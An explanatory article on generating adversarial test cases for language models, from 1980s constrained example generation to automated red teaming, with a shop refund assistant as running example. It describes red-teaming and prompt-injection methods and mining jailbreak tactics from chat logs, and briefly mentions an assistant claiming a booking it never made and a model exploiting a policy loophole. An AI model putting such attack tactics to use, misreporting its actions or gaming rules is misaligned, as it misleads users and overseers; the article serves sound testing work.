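# Generating adversarial test inputs for language models by retrieving, modifying and constructing examples

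## Test cases, red teaming and what counts as a failure

Adversarial test generation means finding or making inputs to which a language model responds badly. Model developers do this, and so do companies that use models in their products, to fix faults before customers or attackers find them.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can assign a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. To produce an answer, the program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is called the prompt. In a product, the prompt usually combines instructions from the company, which the customer never sees, with whatever the customer typed. Because the program normally picks partly by chance, the same prompt can produce a good answer one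 time and a bad one the next. The model being tested is called the target model, though in practice testers often test a model together with the software around it, such as a database it can search or a tool it can use.

### A shop's refund assistant

Suppose a shop runs its website's chat with a language model and lets it issue refunds. The assistant may grant a refund only within 30 days of purchase, for unopened goods, with a receipt. A tester writes a message posing as a customer who bought headphones 12 days ago and has the receipt, but opened the box, tried the headphones once and now wants a refund.

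That message is an input, but it becomes a test only when the tester adds the expected behaviour, which defines which responses pass and which fail. Here, the assistant must not issue the refund and must give the opened box as the reason. The reply "I'm sorry, I can't refund these headphones, because we only take back unopened goods" passes. The reply "You're within 30 days and you have your receipt, so I've issued your refund" fails. Both facts in it are correct, but it leaves out the third condition, that the goods must be unopened.

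A test case consists of an input and the expected behaviour. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term this way, for a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. But in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) use "test case" for the input alone. They used a separate classifier, trained to flag offensive replies, to judge the results.

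Expected behaviour is easier to specify for conventional software than for language models. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) points out that ordinary testing relies on programs that do the same thing every time and on a clear way to tell right output from wrong, and that machine learning breaks both assumptions. A tester can check a calculator's answer to 2 + 2 against the number 4. But there are thousands of acceptable ways to decline a refund, so the expected behaviour has to describe a class of replies, and a judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, has to decide whether a particular reply belongs to it.

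Whether a test catches a failure also depends on what the judge examines. Anthropic distinguishes the text an assistant produces from the state of the world afterwards. For example, a booking assistant can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The shop's assistant could fail in the opposite way, by politely refusing a refund in the chat but issuing it anyway. A tester would miss this failure without checking the payment records.

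Writing down the expected behaviour also shows up holes in the rule. Does day 30 itself count? Is a photograph of the receipt a receipt? What if the courier tore the box open? By Anthropic's standard, a good test case is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two managers of the shop disagree about the torn box, a "failure" there reveals a gap in the policy and very little about the model. The guide has a real example of a doubtful verdict. Claude Opus 4.5, working on a simulated flight booking, used a loophole in the airline's policy and so failed the test as written, although it had found a better solution for the traveller. (An airline might be less pleased, and so might a shop whose assistant was good at finding loopholes in the refund rule.)

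An assistant that refused every refund request would pass every test case in which the right answer is no. The tester therefore also needs a companion case, with the same headphones in a sealed box, where the assistant should grant the refund.

Most of the verdicts in the refund example can come from the shop's records, but testers who look for "harm" have no such records. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid people to provoke its early models. Anthropic chose not to define "harmful" for them because it considered the concept complex and subjective. At each turn the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end of a conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4. This is a reasonable way to explore when nobody yet knows what will turn up, but what counts as a failure then depends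 on each worker's interpretation.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

People use "adversarial" for at least three different things, and an input can fit one description without fitting the others.

Sometimes "adversarial" means only that the tester chose the input because models tend to get it wrong. The headphones message is adversarial in this sense because it meets two of the three conditions, which makes the missing one easy to overlook. Such an input doesn't have to look hostile. Perez and colleagues had a language model write half a million questions of the kind one might ask a stranger, then put them to a chatbot. The classifier labeled only about 2.3% of the questions offensive, but the chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of all the questions, a total of 18,444 failures.

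In machine-learning research the word more often refers to an input that someone has edited until one particular model fails. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. With text, the edit may be a changed letter or a string of nonsense. A tester could try different misspellings of "opened" in the headphones message until the assistant paid out. The resulting fault is real, but it may be peculiar to that model, and Perez and colleagues complain that such edits usually look arbitrary or unintelligible and so reveal little about where and why a model misbehaves. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017) raised another difficulty early on. Unlike image classification, free-text generation often has no right answer, and without some measure of error it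 is unclear what would count as a successful edit. Here too, the tester has to define the expected behaviour first.

The third meaning concerns the writer's intent. A fraudster who has used the headphones for a month and claims that the box is sealed is an adversary in the everyday sense, but an honest customer who misremembers could send the same words. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft's red team plays both parts. They add that when both lead to the same harmful content, the accidental case is probably worse. That seems right, since an ordinary user did nothing to bring it about. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) defines an adversarial attack as any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend, whoever sent it. This definition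 avoids guessing at motives, but it makes nearly every input that exposes a fault an attack, so the term no longer helps to tell such inputs apart.

Intent still matters in practice because a hostile user will reword a refused request and try again, while an honest user mostly won't.

### Red teaming and the people who do it

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system behave badly, in order to fix its faults. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Computer security specialists borrowed it for staged attacks on a company's own networks. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is best understood as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming.

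Definitions of red teaming differ on whether a person has to do the work. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking chatbots in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and concluded that the activity was non-malicious, driven by a wish to find limits, and manual. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes using "people or AI" to explore a system's risks in a structured way. This wider definition is more useful now, because the interviews covered what enthusiasts were doing at the turn of 2023 and deliberately excluded automated attacks. There is also dispute over how much red teaming can prove about safety. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that some appeals to it verge on "security theater".

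Red teamers have varied backgrounds. Anyone who can write a sentence can take part, which was never true of attacks on image classifiers. Microsoft set up a dedicated team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products. OpenAI brings in outside specialists in areas such as the natural sciences and regional politics. Some firms red-team other companies' models under contract, and *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with some of their staff. Anthropic's 324 testers in 2022 came from online job platforms. The job titles in the study by Inie and colleagues range from distinguished engineer to a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

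### Why hand-written tests are slow and uneven

A small set of test cases is easy to write. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple ones taken from real failures, since changes early in a product's life have effects large enough to show up in a small set. Testing more thoroughly takes many more cases, even for a rule as short as the refund rule, which fits in one sentence. A customer may or may not meet each of its three conditions, so there are eight combinations, only one of which earns a refund. If the tester phrases each combination in ten ways in each of five languages, there are 400 test cases. Running each case five times, to allow for chance in the replies, produces 2,000 replies that someone has to judge.

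Writing attacks by hand is slow in real projects too. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks at a rate of at least ten conversations an hour, which comes to up to about 3,900 hours of work. Perez and colleagues cited the cost of human writers as their reason for automating, and generated their half-million questions by giving a model a one-line prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that fully manual testing became impractical at Microsoft as the number of products grew.

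About 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected came from roughly 50 of the workers. The size of the collection makes this unevenness easy to overlook. The attacks mostly reflect the habits and hunches of those 50 people, and more attacks from them won't cover a weakness that none of them thought of.

The security firm Dreadnode found effort even more unevenly spread among users of Crucible, a public site where volunteers try to break language models in set challenges. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users. The median user made 18 attempts, the busiest made 37,698, and 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. Users solved the challenge 69.5% of the time when they used automation and 47.6% when they worked purely by hand. The gap probably overstates the effect of automation, because users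 chose their own methods. The analysis also first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so it partly compares persistent users with casual ones.

Automated attacks also tend to be repetitive. Perez and colleagues trained a model to write questions that would provoke as many offensive replies as possible. In the most aggressive setting it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it repeatedly asked the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. OpenAI reports that automated attacks tend either to repeat known strategies or to try new ones that don't work. People are also still needed to judge some replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges unreliable in specialised fields such as medicine, and they doubt that anyone but a person can assess how a chatbot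 treats a user in distress.

### Counting failures

Red-teaming exercises are usually summarized by the attack success rate, commonly defined as the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards (*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, 2025). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object that many published figures instead measure the share of goals achieved, where the tester tries many times to get a certain bad response and counts one success if any try works.

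If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If the shop's assistant wrongly refunds the opened headphones 2% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong refund in 50 attempts is about 64%. In the Crucible data, 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, while 48.79% of pairings of a user with a challenge ended in a solution.

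Both numbers are correct. The shop should care about the 2% for an honest customer who asks once, but the 64% is closer to the truth for a fraudster, who can open a new chat as often as he likes. A rate can't be interpreted unless it comes with the number of attempts and who judged the replies, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions are frequently ambiguous.

### Three ways to a harder case

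If the assistant handles the headphones correctly, the tester needs a harder case. The shop's files may already contain a complaint about a refund that went wrong, which the tester can retrieve and run. If the files hold only something close, such as a sealed box returned on day 12, the tester can modify it by moving the purchase date back so that the return falls on day 31, which changes the right answer from yes to no. If nothing close exists, the tester can construct a case from a template with slots for the product, the date, the state of the box and the proof of purchase. Edwina Rissland and Elliot Soloway described this procedure in 1980 as constrained example generation. Someone also has to judge whether each case is a fair test and whether the reply fails. Since there are always more possible cases than time to run them, someone has to choose which to try next.

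## Constrained example generation: the original procedure

Constrained example generation means producing an example that meets a stated list of constraints. Rissland and Soloway, in *Overview of an Example Generation System*, describe a program that did this in 1980 for small problems in mathematics and computer science. They wanted examples for teaching and debugging, so generating test data was one of the program's original purposes.

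Rissland and Soloway based the design on how people make up examples. Rissland had studied protocols (records of what someone says and does while working on a problem) of experts and novices doing this task. These people first searched their memory for a known example that would do. If they found none, they changed one that was close. If that failed too, they often built a new example, either by filling in a general model or by combining simpler examples. Rissland and Soloway don't give the number of people or how often somebody skipped a step, so the order describes a common habit and may not be the best strategy. The order does make sense, because looking up a case takes little work, changing one detail takes a little more, and building a case from nothing requires filling in and checking every detail.

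### The parts of the program

The program was written in LISP and had six parts. The retriever searched a store of known examples, and the judge measured how well each one met the constraints. If none met them all, the agenda-keeper ranked the candidates from most to least promising, and the modifier edited them in that order. The constructor filled in templates, such as the outline of a short program with gaps in it. The executive controlled when each part ran.

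If the shop's tester wants an example of a return on day 31, the saved sealed-box case would go to the top of the agenda, because only its date is wrong.

The judge in this program does less than the judge in a test of a language model. It checks whether an example meets the constraints, but Rissland and Soloway describe no step in which it runs the software being debugged. The program therefore generates inputs, and the programmer has to determine the expected behaviour. Rissland and Soloway also planned to use the judge in a tutoring system for students of LISP and Pascal. The tutor would ask a student for an example with certain properties, and the judge would compare the answer with the request to help find what the student had misunderstood.

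The store, called the Examples-space, records each example with attributes such as its class and a rating of its worth, along with links that show which examples the program built from which others. A temporary store holds the judge's measurements and the modifier's candidates for the current problem. If a tester of language models kept similar links and found a mistake in a seed case, such as a wrong purchase date, the tester could follow them to every case that may have inherited it.

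### A list of length three

A LISP list is a row of items in parentheses, and any item can itself be a list. A single symbol or number, such as A or 1, is an atom. The length of a list is the number of items at its top level. The depth of an atom is the number of pairs of parentheses around it. The list (A B C) has length 3, and its first atom, A, has depth 1.

Rissland and Soloway ask the program for a list of length 3 whose first atom has depth 2. The store contains only (A B C), (0 1), (A) and the empty list. They class the first two as standard reference examples and (A) as a start-up example, the sort a beginner meets first. They class the empty list as a counter-example because programs often handle it incorrectly. A tester would keep it because it has caused trouble before, just as they would keep a complaint about a wrong refund.

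The retriever finds no list that meets all the constraints, so the judge's count of satisfied constraints determines which list to modify first. Rissland's paper in the proceedings of a 1980 Canadian artificial intelligence conference (CSCSI, *Proceedings of the Third Biennial Conference*) includes the program's output for an almost identical problem, in which the first atom must have depth 3. None of the four stored lists has an atom deeper than 1, so the counts are the same for both problems.

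| Candidate | Is it a list? | Is its length 3? | Is its first atom at the required depth? | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A B C) | yes | yes | no, depth 1 | 2 |
| (0 1) | yes | no, length 2 | no, depth 1 | 1 |
| (A) | yes | no, length 1 | no, depth 1 | 1 |
| | no | no, length 0 | no, it has no atom | 0 |

The empty list scores zero because LISP treats it as both an atom and a list, and the program's type check returns "atom". The list (A B C) ranks first and is a near miss, since it fails only one constraint.

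The judge also records the size of the failure. The first atom has depth 1 and the constraint requires 2, so the modifier has to increase the depth by 1. Its routine for this puts a pair of parentheses around the atom, turning (A B C) into ((A) B C). The list still has three items, but A is now inside two pairs of parentheses. When the constraint requires a depth of 3, the CSCSI output shows the same routine adding two pairs to make (((A)) B C), and the judge then checks every constraint again. If the judge had returned only "fail", the modifier would have had no basis for choosing which feature to change or in which direction.

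The program then adds ((A) B C) to the store, with a link from (A B C). Rissland and Soloway next request a list of length 3 whose first atom has depth 2 and whose last has depth 3. The program can start from ((A) B C) and reach ((A) B ((C))) with one change, whereas starting from (A B C) would take two.

Rissland, Selfridge and Soloway (1981), in *The Role of Experiences and Examples in Learning Systems*, note that saving solutions makes the order of the problems matter, because each answer can become the starting point for a later one. They also found that the program could search possible edits less carefully when its initial store was richer. Testers therefore have good reason to collect varied seed cases before generating anything. If the first 50 cases saved for the refund assistant are all about late returns, a program that prioritizes near misses will probably keep producing variations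 on late returns.

### When one repair undoes another

The modifier compares the current example with the desired one, chooses a difference and applies an edit that removes it. This method, known as means-ends analysis, comes from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described in 1959. It works well when the constraints are independent, meaning that fixing one does not affect the others.

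One of Rissland and Soloway's problems requires a list of 0s and 1s that is longer than 2 and has at least one element deeper than depth 1. The modifier can start from (0 1), add another 1 to get (0 1 1), and then put parentheses around one of the elements. It can also add the parentheses first, since the order makes no difference, or make both repairs at once by appending (1) to get (0 1 (1)). In a longer example from the CSCSI output, the target is a list of length 5 with its first atom at depth 2 and the next at depth 3. The program starts from (A B C D E), deepens A, and then deepens B to get ((A) ((B)) C D E). Neither edit changes the list's length or the other atom's depth.

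The method has trouble with a request for a list of length 5 that contains a sublist of length 2. Suppose the modifier starts from (A B C) and first adds 1 and 2 to get the right length, making (A B C 1 2). It then groups the last two items to make the sublist, which gives (A B C (1 2)). The sublist is right, but the length is now 4, because the two grouped items count as one.

Adding a 3 at the end would rescue this attempt, giving (A B C (1 2) 3), which meets both constraints. Grouping first would also have worked, since (A B C) becomes ((A B) C) and three more items bring the length to 5. But the modifier needs a way to choose the right order, or at least to detect that its second repair has undone its first. Repeating the repairs until the list meets both constraints isn't always safe either. If the modifier's only method of lengthening a list were to remove inner parentheses, it would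 turn (A B C (1 2)) back into (A B C 1 2), group the last two items again and loop forever.

The judge counts how many constraints a candidate satisfies, which can be a poor guide to how much work remains. Both (A B C 1 2) and (A B C (1 2)) meet two of the three constraints, counting the requirement that the answer be a list. But if each edit either adds an item or groups two neighbours, the first candidate is two edits from a solution and the second is only one.

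Test cases for language models have interacting constraints too. Suppose the shop's tester wants a message of at most 40 words in which the customer gives the purchase date, mentions the receipt and admits to opening the box. The nearest saved message lacks the admission. Adding it brings the message to 46 words, and shortening the message again may remove the mention of the receipt.

Some requests have no solution. Rissland and Soloway point out that satisfying one constraint can make another impossible. Under the refund rule, nobody who has opened the box qualifies for a refund, so a tester who asks for a case where the box has been opened and the assistant should pay a refund will never get a valid one. A program that only repairs examples may keep editing without discovering that no solution exists, and its failure looks the same as failing to find a case that does exist.

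Rissland and Soloway concluded that reducing differences one at a time was not enough. They were considering planning methods, in which a program works out the order of its steps before taking them, but reported no solution.

### Kim's alternative: transforming the constraints

Five years later Myung Kim, at the University of Texas at Austin, built a program that works on the constraints before it has a complete example. In *EGS*, Kim (1985) writes the whole request as one logical formula with variables. An example is a set of values for the variables that makes the formula true. The program rewrites the formula in simpler forms until it can read off the values.

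One of Kim's requests is for a list L and two values X and Y, where X is a member of L, X is less than Y, and Y is less than the first item of L. The program scores the possible next steps and takes the highest-scoring one, which here is a search through stored examples of list membership, with a score of 76. Replacing the whole formula with the definitions of its terms scores −9,000, which makes it a last resort. Only one stored example remains after the search, with X equal to 4 and a list that begins 7, 3, 4. The program puts these values into the formula, so Y must now be greater than 4 and less than 7. A routine for solving inequalities returns 6. The program then assembles the three values and checks them against the original request.

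Leaving Y open lets the program work out what the other choices imply for Y before choosing its value. If the stored list had begun with 5, the remaining conditions would have required a whole number between 4 and 5, and the program could have abandoned that list without trying any value of Y.

The same approach should suit the five-item list problem, though Kim doesn't work through it. The length constraint requires five empty places, and the sublist constraint requires one of them to hold a two-item list. Filling in the places gives a result such as ((A B) C D E F). The program chooses the list's shape before its contents, so no edit has to undo an earlier one.

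Like the earlier program, Kim's retrieves known examples, uses them as building blocks and keeps an agenda. Kim objects that the earlier program could express constraints only as properties with desired values, such as "length: 5", and that its way of modifying examples might not suit more complicated requests. Kim lists results for seven fairly intricate formulas and says that most of the examples took well under ten seconds of computing time. These results are good evidence that the method worked on those formulas, but Kim reports no trial of both programs on the same problems.

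One of the seven formulas comes closer to adversarial testing than anything in the 1980 papers. In it, Kim asked for a list that is already in order but changes when a sorting program sorts it. One answer was (3 5 7 . 2), an irregular list that ends in a bare number instead of the usual end marker. A programmer could easily forget that such lists exist. The constraint describes the failure, so any input that satisfies it is a counterexample to the claim that sorting does not change an ordered list.

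Kim could do this because the program was built on a theorem prover, software that constructs mathematical proofs, and had exact definitions of "ordered" and "sort". To search for wrong refunds in the same way, the shop's tester would need a definition of how the language model turns a message into a reply, in a form a theorem prover could analyze. Nobody has such a definition for a large language model. The tester can still reason about exact constraints on the input, such as the date and the word limit, but has to run the model to find out whether it fails.

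Even the input is only partly suited to the method. Kim argues that an example generator needs concepts with unambiguous definitions, or at least procedures that can compute them. "Bought 31 days ago" meets this requirement, but a tester who wants the input to sound like an honest customer will need a person or a model to judge the result.

Kim's program also required a user to supply and sort the known examples and to write many of the rules for solving particular kinds of formula. Its evaluator checked only whether an example satisfied the request, although Kim thought that choosing good examples from the many possible ones was a central difficulty of the task. Testers of language models have the same difficulty, because thousands of messages can meet the same constraints and most of them may reveal nothing.

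### What the first version lacked

Rissland and Soloway called their program a "first-pass" implementation that did not capture the richness of their model. Besides the trouble with interacting constraints, they were still working out how to maintain the agenda. The program also didn't learn from its results. They planned to have it record which ways of ordering candidates worked best, and start with the edits that had succeeded most often. They still felt that the program had shown the model to be useful. Their handful of worked problems shows that the procedure can work, but they gave no success rate or comparison with a simpler method.

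The next year, Rissland and Soloway worked on some of these gaps in *Constrained Example Generation* (1981), using problems about linear functions to study agendas, records of past attempts, the initial set of examples and the order of problems. By then they treated a solution as a starting example plus a sequence of edits, so the program could gain experience with the edits as well as collect examples.

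Neither of the LISP problems about lists of length 3 and 5 reaches the constructor, which builds an example when modification fails. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005) also leaves the constructor out. It describes the program as retrieving a good example and then modifying it, and calls the program a forerunner of systems that solve a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Rissland and Ashley also used retrieval and modification in HYPO, a later program that made up hypothetical legal cases from real ones.

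## Retrieving known cases

Retrieval means searching a pool of stored cases for one that meets the constraints. Rissland and Soloway's pool held only four lists, so their program could check every list against every constraint. A tester of language models may have thousands of cases to search, most of them written by other people for other products. Some constraints, such as "sounds like an honest customer", also have no exact check. The cases the tester finds then depend on who filled the pool, how they labelled it and how the search ranks the results.

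### Where the pool comes from

Published red-team collections are the easiest source. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) assembled 4,090 cases for an automated red-teaming system at Microsoft Research. They took 760 from three public benchmarks of harmful requests and malicious tasks, and 3,054 from two public sets of attacks on agents (models that can use tools such as email or a database). They generated another 200 agent cases. The remaining 76 include 57 case studies from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Of all the cases, these case studies are the most like incident reports.

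About 80% of this pool therefore concerns agents. Zhang and colleagues sort their cases under 12 risks, ranging from prompt injection (text meant to override the model's instructions) to refusing legitimate requests. None of the 12 is about applying a company's own rules correctly. The shop's tester could borrow cases in which an instruction hidden in a document makes an assistant misuse its tools, but would probably find nothing about opened boxes.

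A pool of inputs that people wrote for one purpose can still miss cases relevant to that purpose. Perez and colleagues compared their machine-written questions with the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which people wrote to provoke chatbots. Of the 100 noun phrases they picked from the machine-written questions because they often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in the people's messages. The people also relied more on rudeness, since about 36% of their opening questions were themselves offensive.

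The shop's chat logs and complaints file would cover its own products and rules, and a complaint about a refund often partly explains what the assistant should have done. Customers complain when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, but they have little reason to report one they received by mistake, so the tester has to look for mistaken refunds in the payment records.

### Indexing by what a case tests

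Each record in the Microsoft pool contains the case's source, its risk category, the ability it exercises, the attack pattern, the prompt, the expected failure and instructions for the judge. With many other lists of attack prompts, the tester has to work out the expected behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cross the 12 risks with nine abilities, such as reasoning or handling several languages, to form a grid of 108 cells, so they can see which combinations have few or no cases. When the system needs a seed case, it looks for one filed under the risk it is about to test.

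A label helps retrieval only if most cases have it and several cases share it. *CBR-RAG* (Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues, 2024) retrieved legal questions and answers to give a language model context before it answered a new question. Searching by act of parliament, the obvious index, would have missed most of the 2,084 Australian cases, because 57% named no act. It would usually have returned a single case from the rest, because only 44 of the 785 acts named appeared in more than one case.

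Product names would also be a poor index for the refund assistant, because a late headphone return has more in common with a late kettle return than with a headphone return that lacks a receipt. The tester would do better to record the days since purchase, the state of the box and the proof of purchase, and file each case under the refund condition it fails.

### Text similarity and the wrong neighbour

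Many systems search by the similarity of the text instead, which needs no labels. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared items. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

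Suppose the tester wants cases like this one: "I bought these headphones 31 days ago. The box is sealed and I have the receipt." The assistant should refuse because the return is a day late. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose this message's embedding is (3, 4, 0) and the pool holds two other messages.

| Stored message | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Should the assistant refund? |
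|---|---|---|---|
| "I bought these headphones 13 days ago. The box is sealed and I have the receipt." | (3, 4, 1) | 25 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.98 | yes |
| "Never got round to opening the kettle I picked up five weeks back. Receipt's here. Money back please?" | (4, 0, 3) | 12 / (5 × 5) = 0.48 | no |

The search ranks the 13-day message first, although its correct answer is the opposite of the one the tester needs. The kettle message, which fails the same condition as the original, comes last. If the tester copied the expected behaviour from the nearest neighbour, an assistant that followed the rule would fail the new test case.

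The embeddings in the table are invented, but real models also have trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 13 embedding models and several number formats, the right answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With two-digit whole numbers, the average was 52.5%, and the best model reached 55.2%. Deng and colleagues left out dates because comparing them is more complex, so they didn't test anything quite like the refund messages, but a tester still has no reason to trust an embedding to separate 31 days from 13.

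The simple fix is to store the day count as a number. A program can then select the cases with more than 30 days and rank only those by text similarity.

A search can also combine several comparisons. Wiratunga and colleagues scored each stored case with a weighted sum of the new question's similarity to the stored question (weight 0.25), to the supporting legal passage (0.40), and to the names and identifiers in that passage (0.35). This worked best when they retrieved three cases. However, they had only 32 test questions. A model had written each one from two stored cases, and retrieval counted as correct when it found those two. Adding the retrieved cases to the prompt raised the similarity between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.897 to 0.914. That score was also a cosine similarity, so an answer with the wrong number in it might still have scored well.

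### Using a case unchanged

A tester can reuse a retrieved case unchanged only if its expected behaviour is still correct. If the shop extends its return period to 45 days over Christmas, the right answer to the 31-day message changes from no to yes. If testers record which condition each case tests, they can easily find the affected cases when the policy changes.

The clearest use for an unchanged case is as a regression test, which checks that a fixed fault has not come back. Zhou proposes a frozen suite of regression tests made up of a product's core tasks and past failures. The company reruns the suite whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or the document ranking, and after any major update to the documents. The checks stay the same, but the wording of the answers can change. Red teamers turn each new successful attack into a reproducible case and add it to the suite. Zhou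 illustrates the proposal with an assistant for a clinical research platform but doesn't measure how many faults such a suite catches.

Passing a regression test can mean very little if the developers fixed only that case. For example, the shop could add "never refund opened headphones" to the assistant's instructions. The assistant would then pass the test on the saved headphones message but still refund opened kettles.

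A related problem is that developers can train on published cases, and some collections exist for that purpose. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) released 262,000 prompt-response pairs, including attacks, as safety training material. A model trained on this set may handle its attacks well and still fail on close variants of them.

Test cases can also enter training data by accident, since developers gather so much text from the web. Perez and colleagues searched half a million of their chatbot's replies for runs of 13 consecutive words that also occurred in its training text, and found 1,709 replies that contained one. In 821 of them, the passage had occurred in the training text exactly once. A model that repeats a passage won't necessarily pass a test based on it, but a tester can't assume that an obscure case is new to a model just because only one website carries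 it. Private cases from the shop's own records are safer, as long as nobody passes them to the model's developer for training.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of using stored cases. In one condition, they sent the stored prompts to the target models unchanged. In the other, an adaptive system used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new tests, drawing on a retrieved seed case for every fourth test and sometimes for tests in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the replies in both conditions. For every target model with results from both, the adaptive system found a higher share of failures and a higher average risk.

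The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting a case, because the unchanged prompts ran in dataset order, whereas the adaptive system ran more of its tests on risks where it had already found failures. Zhang and colleagues warn that their figures describe what each method discovers, not how often a model fails in use. The unchanged case is still the right one for checking whether an old fault has returned, because a rewritten case may fail because of a different fault.

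The Microsoft system labels every test as a replayed seed, an adapted or expanded seed, or a case written without a seed. Like the links in Rissland and Soloway's store, the labels let a tester trace a case to its source. They record how the system made the test but don't measure how much the text differs from its seed. The label "adaptation" could apply to a near copy of the seed or to a message that has almost nothing in common with it.

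### Retrieved cases as examples for a generator

A retrieved case can also serve as an example in a prompt that asks a language model to write similar cases. Perez and colleagues called their version stochastic few-shot generation, in which the prompt contains a few examples chosen at random.

They started with their half-million machine-written questions and the classifier's estimate, for each one, of the probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. To write a new question, they drew five old ones from the pool, added them to the prompt as the start of a numbered list and let the model continue the list. The probability of drawing question *x*, to which the chatbot had given reply *y*, followed this formula:

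p(x) ∝ e^(r(x, y) / T)

Here *r* is the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, *T* is the temperature, and ∝ means "is proportional to". With *T* at 0.1, the value in the main experiment, a question that scored 0.9 is e^8, or about 2,981, times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0.1. With *T* at 1, it is only 2.2 times as likely. If 4 questions in a pool of 100 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the first draw picks one of the 4 about 99% of the time when *T* is 0.1 and 8% of the time when *T* is 1.

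When a model with 280 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) wrote the questions, the share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% without examples to 7.7% with them. Perez and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter question generator against the same chatbot at four temperatures.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, no examples | 4.3% | 4.8% |
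| 7B model, T = 1 | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| 7B model, T = 0.1 | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| 7B model, T = 0.01 | 11.4% | 24.2% |
| 7B model, T = 0.001 | 13.4% | 36.1% |
| People (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 11.7% | 35.6% |

At the lowest temperature, the rate of offensive replies was about three times the rate without examples, and the questions were about as varied by the standard measures. But the share of offensive questions was more than seven times as high. The generator had copied the simplest feature the successful examples shared, their offensiveness, and it is less surprising for a chatbot to reply offensively to such questions than to polite ones.

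The classifier's mistakes also affect the generated inputs, because its scores determine which examples the generator sees. If the classifier wrongly marked the refund assistant's polite refusals as failures, the prompt would fill with requests that the assistant had handled correctly, and the generator would write more like them.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) describes the same formula, temperature and number of examples, which shows how easily others could reuse the method. For whole conversations, Perez and colleagues instead retrieved examples from the human collection, drawing two at a time from 85 dialogues in which a chatbot had given at least seven offensive replies.

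### Mining tactics from real conversations

An old case can be useful for the way the user asked, because the same tactic can be reused in other requests. For example, a customer can claim that a manager has already approved the refund, whatever the product and whichever refund condition the customer fails to meet. Jiang and colleagues searched for such tactics in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of conversations between chatbots and ordinary users who had not been asked to attack them.

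Jiang and colleagues first took conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, gave the users' prompts to a model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful reply. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. For each prompt in the full set, GPT-4 then extracted the underlying plain request and listed the tactics applied to it, including any that the 35 definitions did not cover. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics. They grouped mentions whose definitions had similar embeddings, using a similarity threshold of 0.75, which gave 5,688 groups.

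For comparison, the same analysis of 400 attacks from an automated method called PAIR found 162 groups. The logs yielded many more groups, but they also supplied 42 times as many prompts, and PAIR produced slightly more distinct groups per prompt. A fairer comparison is the average number of tactics in a single prompt, which was 6.3 for the users and 4.6 for PAIR.

The two logs also differed from each other. WildChat yielded 3,903 groups and LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526, while the combined set had 5,688. If the groups stayed the same when the sets were merged, only 741 appeared in both. So even a very large log of real conversations seems to miss much of what users elsewhere try. Both logs passed through the same moderation filter, so the pool excludes any attack that the filter missed in both prompt and reply.

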